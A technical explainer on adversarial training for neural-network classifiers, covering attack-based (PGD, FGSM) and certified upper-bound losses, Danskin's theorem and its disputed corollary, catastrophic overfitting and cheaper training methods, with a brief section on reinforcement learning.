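# Adversarial training: attack-based and certified losses in supervised learning, and their weaker results in reinforcement learning

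## The worst-case loss and its two bounds

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a neural network resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the correct answers. Adversarial training aims to lower the loss on the most damaging small alteration of each training example. Finding that alteration exactly takes far too long for any network of useful size, so practitioners use either a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the loss on an altered input found by an attack, or an upper bound, which is a value that the loss provably cannot exceed under any allowed alteration. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Researchers have also applied both approaches to reinforcement learning, where the network picks actions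 for an agent, but the gains have been smaller and less dependable.

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. In 2004, researchers were already describing how spammers got past filters by padding messages with innocent words. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign it to a class of their choosing. They succeeded with every network and image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled every photograph in a set as an ostrich after changes too faint to notice.

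The altered images fooled the network because the changes were chosen, not because they were large. On handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that networks trained on digits with added random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for training without noise. The effects of random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out, while those of chosen changes add up, so a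 defence has to train on chosen changes.

### The perturbation set and the min-max objective

Whether a network is robust depends on what the attacker may do, so every result comes with a perturbation set, which contains all the changes an attacker may make to an input. The usual set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which lets the attacker shift each pixel up or down by at most ε, independently of the others.

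Pixels commonly take 256 brightness levels, so ε is usually written as a fraction of 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A shift of 8/255 is about 3% of the range from black to white. The perturbation sets are kept small so that the right answer does not change, and an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Handwritten digits tolerate much larger changes because they are nearly pure black and white. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) allows 0.3 of the full range on MNIST, the standard digit collection. The paper also gives an upper limit of 0.5, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than that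 can turn any image into uniform grey.

These sizes are conventions, and people dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out the attacked images almost perfectly. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting small pixel shifts is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient, because an attacker could also rotate an image or change its colours. The ε-ball is best treated as a crude measure that is still precise enough to state an objective.

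Mądry and colleagues state it as follows, with θ for the network's weights, (x, y) for an input and its correct label, δ for a perturbation, S for the perturbation set and L for the loss:

minimise over θ the expected value, over (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

The maximum is the worst-case loss at x. Searching for it is the inner maximisation, and training is the outer minimisation. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses that the maximisation is inside the minimisation, so the attacker moves second and knows the weights.

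This objective is attractive because a small value guarantees that adversarial examples are absent or rare. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A network that misclassifies an input assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss at an image is below 0.69, the perturbation set around that image therefore contains no adversarial example. Similarly, if the mean worst-case loss over a data set is 0.069, at most a tenth of the images can have an adversarial example, because each one that does has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69.

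### Linear classifiers, where the maximum is exact

For one kind of model the inner maximisation needs no search. A linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes w·x + b and answers with the sign. Its margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Shifting pixel i by δᵢ changes the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The worst the attacker can do with that pixel is to lower the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and nothing prevents the attacker from doing the worst at every pixel at once. The lowest margin in the perturbation set is therefore

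y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The penalty grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. If a model classifies 784-pixel digit images and its weights average 0.02 in absolute value, an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the margin by almost 4. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell threes from sevens, and an attack with the same ε raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

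To train such a model adversarially, one subtracts the penalty from the margin inside the loss and minimises as usual. This resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that the adversarial penalty fades once the margin is large, because the loss flattens out there, while the weight decay penalty remains.

### Bounding the maximum from below and from above

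Deep networks have no such formula. Their standard building block, the ReLU, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is linear and the calculation above applies. But a perturbation of size ε can switch many units, and an exact method has to work through the combinations. The problem is NP-complete, and exact verifiers take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case, as De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave a commercial solver ten minutes per test image and still needed a fallback for time-outs. That is tolerable for an evaluation, but training would require an exact solution for every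 image on every pass through the data.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, repeatedly takes a gradient step towards higher loss and then projects the result back onto the perturbation set. It ends at an allowed perturbation, so the loss there, called the lower-bound loss, cannot exceed the maximum over all allowed perturbations. A better attack brings the lower-bound loss closer to that maximum.

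A proof can bound the maximum loss from above. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) consider all the outputs that the network can produce from inputs in the perturbation set. These outputs form a complicated shape, so Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger, simpler one and look for the worst point there. The larger shape contains every output an attacker can reach, plus some that no allowed input produces, so its worst point is at least as bad as the real worst case. The loss computed from such proved limits is the upper-bound loss. Gowal and colleagues use a very simple version, in which they take the lowest score that their limits allow for the correct class and the highest for every other class, then put these into the ordinary loss as if a single input had produced them all.

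Papers report accuracy more often than loss, which reverses the direction of the two bounds. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no allowed perturbation causes an error. Croce and colleagues note that attacks overestimate the true share of robust inputs, while certificates underestimate it, often badly if the network was not trained for certification.

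Reducing the lower-bound loss doesn't guarantee that a network is robust, because the network may only have become harder for that attack to search. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that held-out data give an unbiased estimate of the average loss, whereas an attack tends to underestimate the worst-case loss. They call this gap "obscurity to an adversary", and it can be very large. One ImageNet defence had an accuracy of 75% under its original evaluation and 0% under their stronger attack. The gap can also be modest. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, at 47%, showed no such collapse. A low training loss doesn't show whether the gap is large or modest.

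An upper-bound loss below 0.69 at an input guarantees that the worst-case loss is also below 0.69, so no allowed perturbation changes the answer. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) states that minimising the upper bound "provably reduces the worst-case loss". That is a little too strong, since the worst-case loss can rise for a while even while the upper bound falls. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, say "usually", which is safer. They also decline to call this kind of training a certified defence, because it gives no certificates for unseen data. Certifying a new input requires computing the bound again for that input. Wong and Kolter show that such a check flags every adversarial example within the perturbation set, along with some harmless inputs.

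A high upper-bound loss is harder to interpret because it may reflect either a vulnerable network or a loose proof. De Palma also describes a practical drawback to each kind of training. Networks trained on attacks resist similar attacks well, but verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time. Networks trained on proved bounds are easy to certify but do worse on ordinary images.

### A network small enough to check by hand

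One input and two ReLUs are enough to produce both errors. Let the margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5,

with x = 0 as the clean input and ε = 1, so that the attacker may pick any x from −1 to 1. Between 0 and 1 both units are active, their slopes cancel, and the margin stays flat at 1.5. Between −1 and 0 only ReLU(x + 1) is active. The margin there is x + 1.5, which falls to 0.5 at x = −1. That is the true worst case, and since it is positive, the network is right on every allowed input.

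If PGD starts at x = 0.5, the gradient is zero, so the attack never moves and returns a margin of 1.5. Bounding each ReLU separately gives a provable lower bound. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. No input has a margin that low, because ReLU(x + 1) reaches 0 only at x = −1 and ReLU(x) reaches 1 only at x = 1. The separate bounds do not account for both units having the same input x.

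The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m), is cross-entropy for two classes. It turns the three margins into three losses:

| How the margin was obtained | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from x = 0.5 (lower-bound loss) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Exact worst case, at x = −1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Separate bounds on each ReLU (upper-bound loss) | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The threshold of 0.69 falls between the last two rows, so the network is robust but the proof fails to show it. If the constant in m(x) is lowered from 0.5 to −0.5, the error is reversed, and the attack still finds a positive margin of 0.5 although the network is now wrong at x = −1. If the constant is raised above 1, the separate bounds are enough to prove robustness.

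Both bounds can be tightened. A random starting point has a one-half probability of landing on the flat half of the interval; otherwise, PGD reaches x = −1, so ten random starts would miss the worst case about once in a thousand tries. Random restarts are less reliable on real networks. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten random starts, found no perturbation that changed the network's answer. Exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

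To prove a lower bound on the margin, Wong and Kolter bound each ReLU's output by a linear function of its input. In the toy network, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The other unit's input is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The margin is then at least (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, whose minimum over the allowed inputs is 0.5, the exact answer. Yet a tighter bound tends not to make a better training loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that methods using the loose interval bounds currently get the best results.

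### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled data set with an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which a neural network computes in deep reinforcement learning. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as one game of Pong. Rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest Q-value in the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of that equation, and it acts by choosing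 the action with the highest Q-value. Its training targets therefore depend on its own estimates, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed. Researchers have trained agents on both lower and upper bounds of the loss under attack, but *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) describes the success as "more modest" than in supervised learning.

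## Training on the attack's answer: PGD adversarial training

In supervised learning, the standard way to train on the lower-bound loss is PGD adversarial training, which took its present form in a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. For every batch of training images, the procedure attacks the current network and trains it on the attacked images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues used many gradient steps per attack, where most earlier work had used one, and argued from experiments that this comes close to solving the inner maximisation.

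### The algorithm

The attack begins at a random point in the ε-ball, by adding to each pixel an independent random shift between −ε and ε. It then repeats one step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, α is the step size, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attack keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α. One reason to use signs is that, for a linear classifier, such a step of size ε gives the exact worst case. Mądry and colleagues use them because they make the step size easier to choose. A single step with α = ε from the clean image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack Goodfellow and colleagues used.

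Π is the projection back onto the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its clean value. For example, if pixels run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with a clean value of 100 may take any value from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection clips to 108. The pixel stays there until its gradient changes sign.

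After k steps the attack stops, and an ordinary weight update follows. In pseudocode, with η for the learning rate:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← a random value in [−ε, ε] for every pixel
    repeat k times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← δ clipped to [−ε, ε], with x + δ kept in the valid pixel range
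    θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, holding δ fixed
```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and 7 steps of size 2. Those steps can move a pixel by up to 14, slightly less than the full width of its allowed range, 16. For MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. When they later tested the networks at other values of ε, they took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, enough to reach the edge of the ball from any starting point. In training they ran the attack only once per image in each batch, because each image gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

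Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as a normal training step. With k attack steps per weight update, training takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as usual, which is 8 times for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times for MNIST. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation to this search for attacks, and proposes replacing the search with a penalty on a fixed set of sensitive directions, computed from which units are active.

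### What the first networks achieved

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, a deep design with shortcut connections between layers, and made its layers ten times wider than usual. Ordinary training brought it to 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. PGD training gave these results:

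| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack in the tests | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by almost 8 points. The table also shows that the training attack had not found the worst case. With 20 steps instead of 7, PGD made the model misclassify another 4% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

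In 2017, Mądry and colleagues knew of no other network that had reached similar figures against such a broad set of attacks, though they called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Stronger attacks have since lowered their figures somewhat, and the RobustBench leaderboard now includes CIFAR-10 networks with a robust accuracy of about 70% at the same ε.

MNIST was easier because the network could learn to threshold the pixels, as they found by inspecting its first layer. Of the 32 filters in that layer, the trained network used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Each filter therefore computed ReLU(ax − b) for every pixel x, which rescales the image and applies a threshold. The output is zero for any pixel darker than b/a, so brightening a black pixel by at most 0.3 has no effect if b/a is above 0.3. Thresholding removes little information from digits because most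 of their pixels are close to black or white, but colour photographs have no such gap between dark and light.

The network learned these thresholds during adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues built the thresholds and other features they had noticed into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack made it misclassify every test image. The learned thresholds also seem to have been tuned to the training ε. Robust accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the attack's ε slightly exceeded the training value of 0.3, while on CIFAR-10 it declined smoothly as ε grew.

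### A hundred thousand starting points

The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the perturbation, so gradient steps may end at a local maximum far below the highest one. Earlier researchers concluded that the inner maximisation was intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. To measure how serious the problem was, Mądry and colleagues tested both ordinary and PGD-trained networks on five test images from each data set. They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-ball around each image and ran every search until the loss stopped rising.

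For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. PGD-trained networks had much lower final losses than ordinary ones.

The searches ended at different points. The final perturbations were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball around an image seems to contain a great many separate maxima of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that ordinary training works because the many local minima of the training loss are about equally good.

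Two perturbed inputs can have similar losses even when only one of them is misclassified. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, accuracy was 91.8% under 100-step PGD from a single start and 89.3% with 20 restarts, so for about one digit in forty, the attack's success depended on where it started.

### The first-order adversary

The clustered losses led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no first-order attack will find significantly higher losses than PGD does. First-order attacks use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists all of them. Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker can break it in a realistic amount of computing time. They considered the limit to first-order attacks similarly natural, because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning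 uses gradients.

They had no proof, and conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. If 100,000 uniformly random starts never lead to such a maximum, then with 95% confidence the starting points that would lead to one fill less than about 0.003% of the ball. This bound is strong evidence about random starts but weaker evidence about an attacker who chooses starting points cleverly, and it applies only to the handful of images in the experiment.

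The group also invited outsiders to test the conjecture, and it was nearly right for the two networks and the perturbation set tested. In *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the group published a PGD-trained network and kept a public ranking of attacks on it. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021 the best submitted attack had reduced it to 88.00%. PGD from more varied starting points reduced it to 88.13%. In the companion contest, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), 20-step PGD with ten restarts reduced accuracy to 45.21%, and the leading attack in August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%.

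The MNIST network did worse when the perturbation set changed. Mądry and colleagues also attacked it under an ℓ₂ limit, which restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, which is enough to make some digits ambiguous to a person. They first interpreted this as significant resistance, but withdrew that interpretation in a later version of the paper because an attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, had shown the network to be far more brittle. PGD probably failed because of the thresholds in the network's first layer. Wherever a threshold unit outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so it gives PGD no information about how to change the input.

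The conjecture doesn't cover gradient-free attacks, so this result is not strictly a counterexample. But Mądry and colleagues had also argued that the guarantee would be even stronger against attackers without access to gradients, since they have less information. On this network, the gradient-free attack did better than PGD.

The attack also maximises cross-entropy, although the goal is to make the network misclassify the image. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) criticises the use of the same objective for attacker and trainer. In a talk of the same title, Cevher explains that cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the number of errors. Minimising it therefore helps the trainer limit errors, but maximising it does not guarantee that the attacker causes any.

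An example with three classes shows this. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each wrong class 0.30, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second makes the network answer incorrectly. An attack that solved the inner maximisation perfectly would therefore choose the first and miss the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker search once for each wrong class, maximising the difference between that class's score and the correct class's score, and keep the best result. On the public MNIST network, the choice of objective made little difference. An attack of this general type left accuracy at 88.85%, less than a percentage point below the result for PGD with 50 restarts.

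### Danskin's theorem

The weight update raises a separate problem because it holds the perturbation fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Training should follow the gradient of φ(θ), the worst-case loss at one image for weights θ. It is not obvious that this equals the gradient of the loss at one attacked image.

Mądry and colleagues appeal to a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. It has three conditions. The perturbation set must be compact (closed and bounded, as the ε-ball is), the loss must be differentiable in the weights for every perturbation, and that gradient must vary continuously with both weights and perturbation. Then, if the weights move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

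φ′(θ; h) = maximum of h · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y) over all δ* that attain the worst-case loss.

If only one perturbation attains the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation a little, but this shift adds nothing to the loss to first order, because the perturbation was already at a maximum. The trainer can therefore treat the attacked image as a fixed training image.

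The linear classifier is an example of this. Its worst-case margin includes a penalty of ε|wᵢ| for each pixel, so the derivative with respect to a non-zero weight wᵢ is yxᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). The worst perturbation is δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ). If we hold δ fixed and differentiate the plain margin y(w·(x + δ) + b), we get y(xᵢ + δᵢ), which is the same number because y² = 1. This fails when wᵢ is zero, because shifting pixel i then has no effect on the margin, so no single perturbation is the worst, and |wᵢ| has no derivative at zero.

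### The disputed corollary

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary to the theorem, that the negative gradient at any worst-case perturbation, if nonzero, is a direction in which φ decreases, even when several perturbations tie for worst. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this corollary is false.

Their counterexample, which Cevher works through, has one weight θ, one perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so an attack may return δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the update lowers θ to some negative value −η. The worst perturbation is then δ = −1, and the worst-case loss has risen from zero to η. A smaller learning rate does not help, because θ = 0 was already the minimum. The mistake in the original proof is to conclude that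 φ falls in the direction opposite the gradient because it rises along the gradient. That holds for smooth functions but not for |θ| at zero, which rises in both directions.

It is harder to tell how often this matters in practice. Exact ties must be rare, but the experiment with 100,000 starts showed that near-ties are common. Cevher presents similar measurements, in which PGD from different starts ends at well-separated perturbations with nearly equal losses. The theorem still holds at a near-tie, but possibly only for steps much smaller than those used in training. If θ is 0.01 in the example, δ = 1 is the only worst perturbation and the gradient is correct. Yet a step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes θ to −0.09 and raises the worst-case loss ninefold. PGD's weight update is therefore harder to justify when there are many good maxima, even though they made PGD look like a reliable attack.

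The remedy is to use several perturbations at once. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version of Danskin's theorem, for losses convex in the weights, that replaces the single gradient with the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied perturbations. In the example, that set runs from −1 to 1 and so contains zero, which correctly means that θ should stay where it is. Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on the same principle. DDi uses a finite number of adversarial examples to approximate the steepest descent direction for the full, infinite set (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024).

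On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable, but only in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch). Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still does better with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. Correcting the error in the corollary has therefore not produced a better method for the networks people usually train.

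### The other assumptions

ReLU networks also break the theorem's smoothness condition. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have measure zero, so training will never land exactly on one, but a training step can still cross one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that in ReLU networks, the gradients at two nearby weight settings may differ by a fixed amount however close the settings are, which makes the loss landscape for adversarial training more "craggy".

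PGD also returns only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues suggest shrinking the perturbation set to a region in which the perturbation that PGD found is the true maximum. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to that region. This justifies the update only against that weaker attacker, and the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on training working well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version for approximate maximisers, but this version still requires a continuously differentiable function and so excludes ReLUs.

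Adversarial training may fail to converge even if each step is correct. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, study a game in which attacker and classifier take turns, each giving the best response to the other's last move. They prove that the process may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although a robust equilibrium exists. PGD training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, so the result does not carry over directly. In practice, gradients are also a problem. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, found that they are larger and vary more than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser.

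In the runs of Mądry and colleagues, however, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both data sets. This is good evidence that the updates work against PGD, but weaker evidence that they lower the true worst-case loss, which nobody measured.

### Why small networks fail

A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the boxes of width 2ε around them. A robust classifier's boundary must avoid every box, so it may have to bend a good deal. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected PGD training to need larger networks. They tested this on MNIST, starting with a network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 fully connected units, then repeatedly doubling its size.

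After PGD training, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate classifiers. No attack can change a constant answer. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth has a loss of about 2.3 on every input, attacked or not. If a small network cannot get its worst-case loss below that by using the image, it does better by ignoring the image.

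On CIFAR-10, PGD training gave the original network a clean accuracy of 79.4% and a robust accuracy of 43.7% under 20-step PGD. A network ten times as wide reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Extra width did not replace adversarial training. With ordinary training, the wide network reached only 3.5% under the same attack and the narrow one 0.8%. When trained on FGSM images, both networks scored 0.0% under that attack.

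The training losses differ far more than the accuracies. On attacked training images, the average loss was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one. Since every misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of its attacked training images. The same seven-step attack made it misclassify half of the test images. Mądry and colleagues hoped that still larger networks would raise the CIFAR-10 result, but the wide network had almost no training loss left to remove. Its main weakness was that its robustness on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

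## When the attack used in training is too weak

Most of the computation in PGD training goes to the attack steps, so researchers have long tried to use only one. Training on images from FGSM, a single-step attack, takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. But with a single-step attack, the loss on attacked images often falls because the loss surface has changed shape and the attack now ends at a harmless perturbation. This happened to the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

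### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described an early symptom of training on a weak attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Their ImageNet networks, trained on FGSM images, classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, although an attack should never make classification easier. FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label by a simple fixed rule, and the networks had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and recommended computing the attack from another label, such as the network's own prediction.

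That removes the leak but doesn't make the network robust. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an ImageNet network that was trained on single-step attacks towards a chosen wrong class. It resisted those attacks, but a multi-step attack of the same kind broke it completely.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, named by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) in *Fast is better than free*, is a more abrupt failure. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to near zero partway through training, while the network still resists FGSM, the attack used to train it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a case on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about the same as these networks' accuracy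 on clean images.

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier because the gradient points the same way everywhere in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds for a deep network by taking the cosine between the gradients at a clean image and at a random point in the ε-ball around it, averaged over images. This gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and 0 when the two gradients are perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

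A network with two ReLUs can reproduce the problem. Let a single input shift by δ between −1 and 1, and let the network compute the margin |4δ − 2| − 1. The clean margin, at δ = 0, is 1. The margin falls as δ increases from 0, so FGSM takes its full step to δ = 1, where the margin is 1 again. The logistic loss is 0.31 at both points, so it doesn't reveal the error at δ = 0.5, where the margin is −1 and the loss is 1.31. PGD with a step size of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5 in two steps.

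Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a single filter in a network they trained with only four convolutional filters. That filter became an edge detector, and its weights kept growing. Edge detectors amplify fine-grained noise, so a small perturbation switched many ReLUs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no single part responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

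Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to observe the collapse at a finer scale. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and tested points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but about three quarters of the robustness disappeared. The training loss therefore gives gradient descent almost no signal for undoing the damage.

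*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) links the collapse to backdoor attacks, in which a planted pattern in the input triggers a particular answer. In this account, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as a trigger, which is similar to what Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016.

### Cheaper training that holds up

Shafahi and colleagues kept several attack steps while adding almost no training time. One backward pass through the network can yield the gradients for both the weights and the image, so their method uses each pass to update both. It trains on the same batch m times in a row, changing the weights and the perturbation each time, and cuts the number of epochs by a factor of m. The next batch starts from the last perturbation. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary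 training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% of the PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, a machine with four GPUs took about two days to train a network that kept 43% accuracy under attacks with ε = 2/255.

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation did not start at zero. They added PGD's random start to FGSM, which amounts to PGD training with a single step. At ε = 8/255, FGSM training from a zero start gave 0.00% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The random start raised this to 44.0%, and a slightly larger step, α = 10/255, raised it to 46.1%. With α = 16/255, it fell back to 0.00%.

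They also reported training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code. The single-step attack accounts for only a small part of this speedup. PGD training also reached 45% in 17 minutes when it used the same smaller network, faster learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic.

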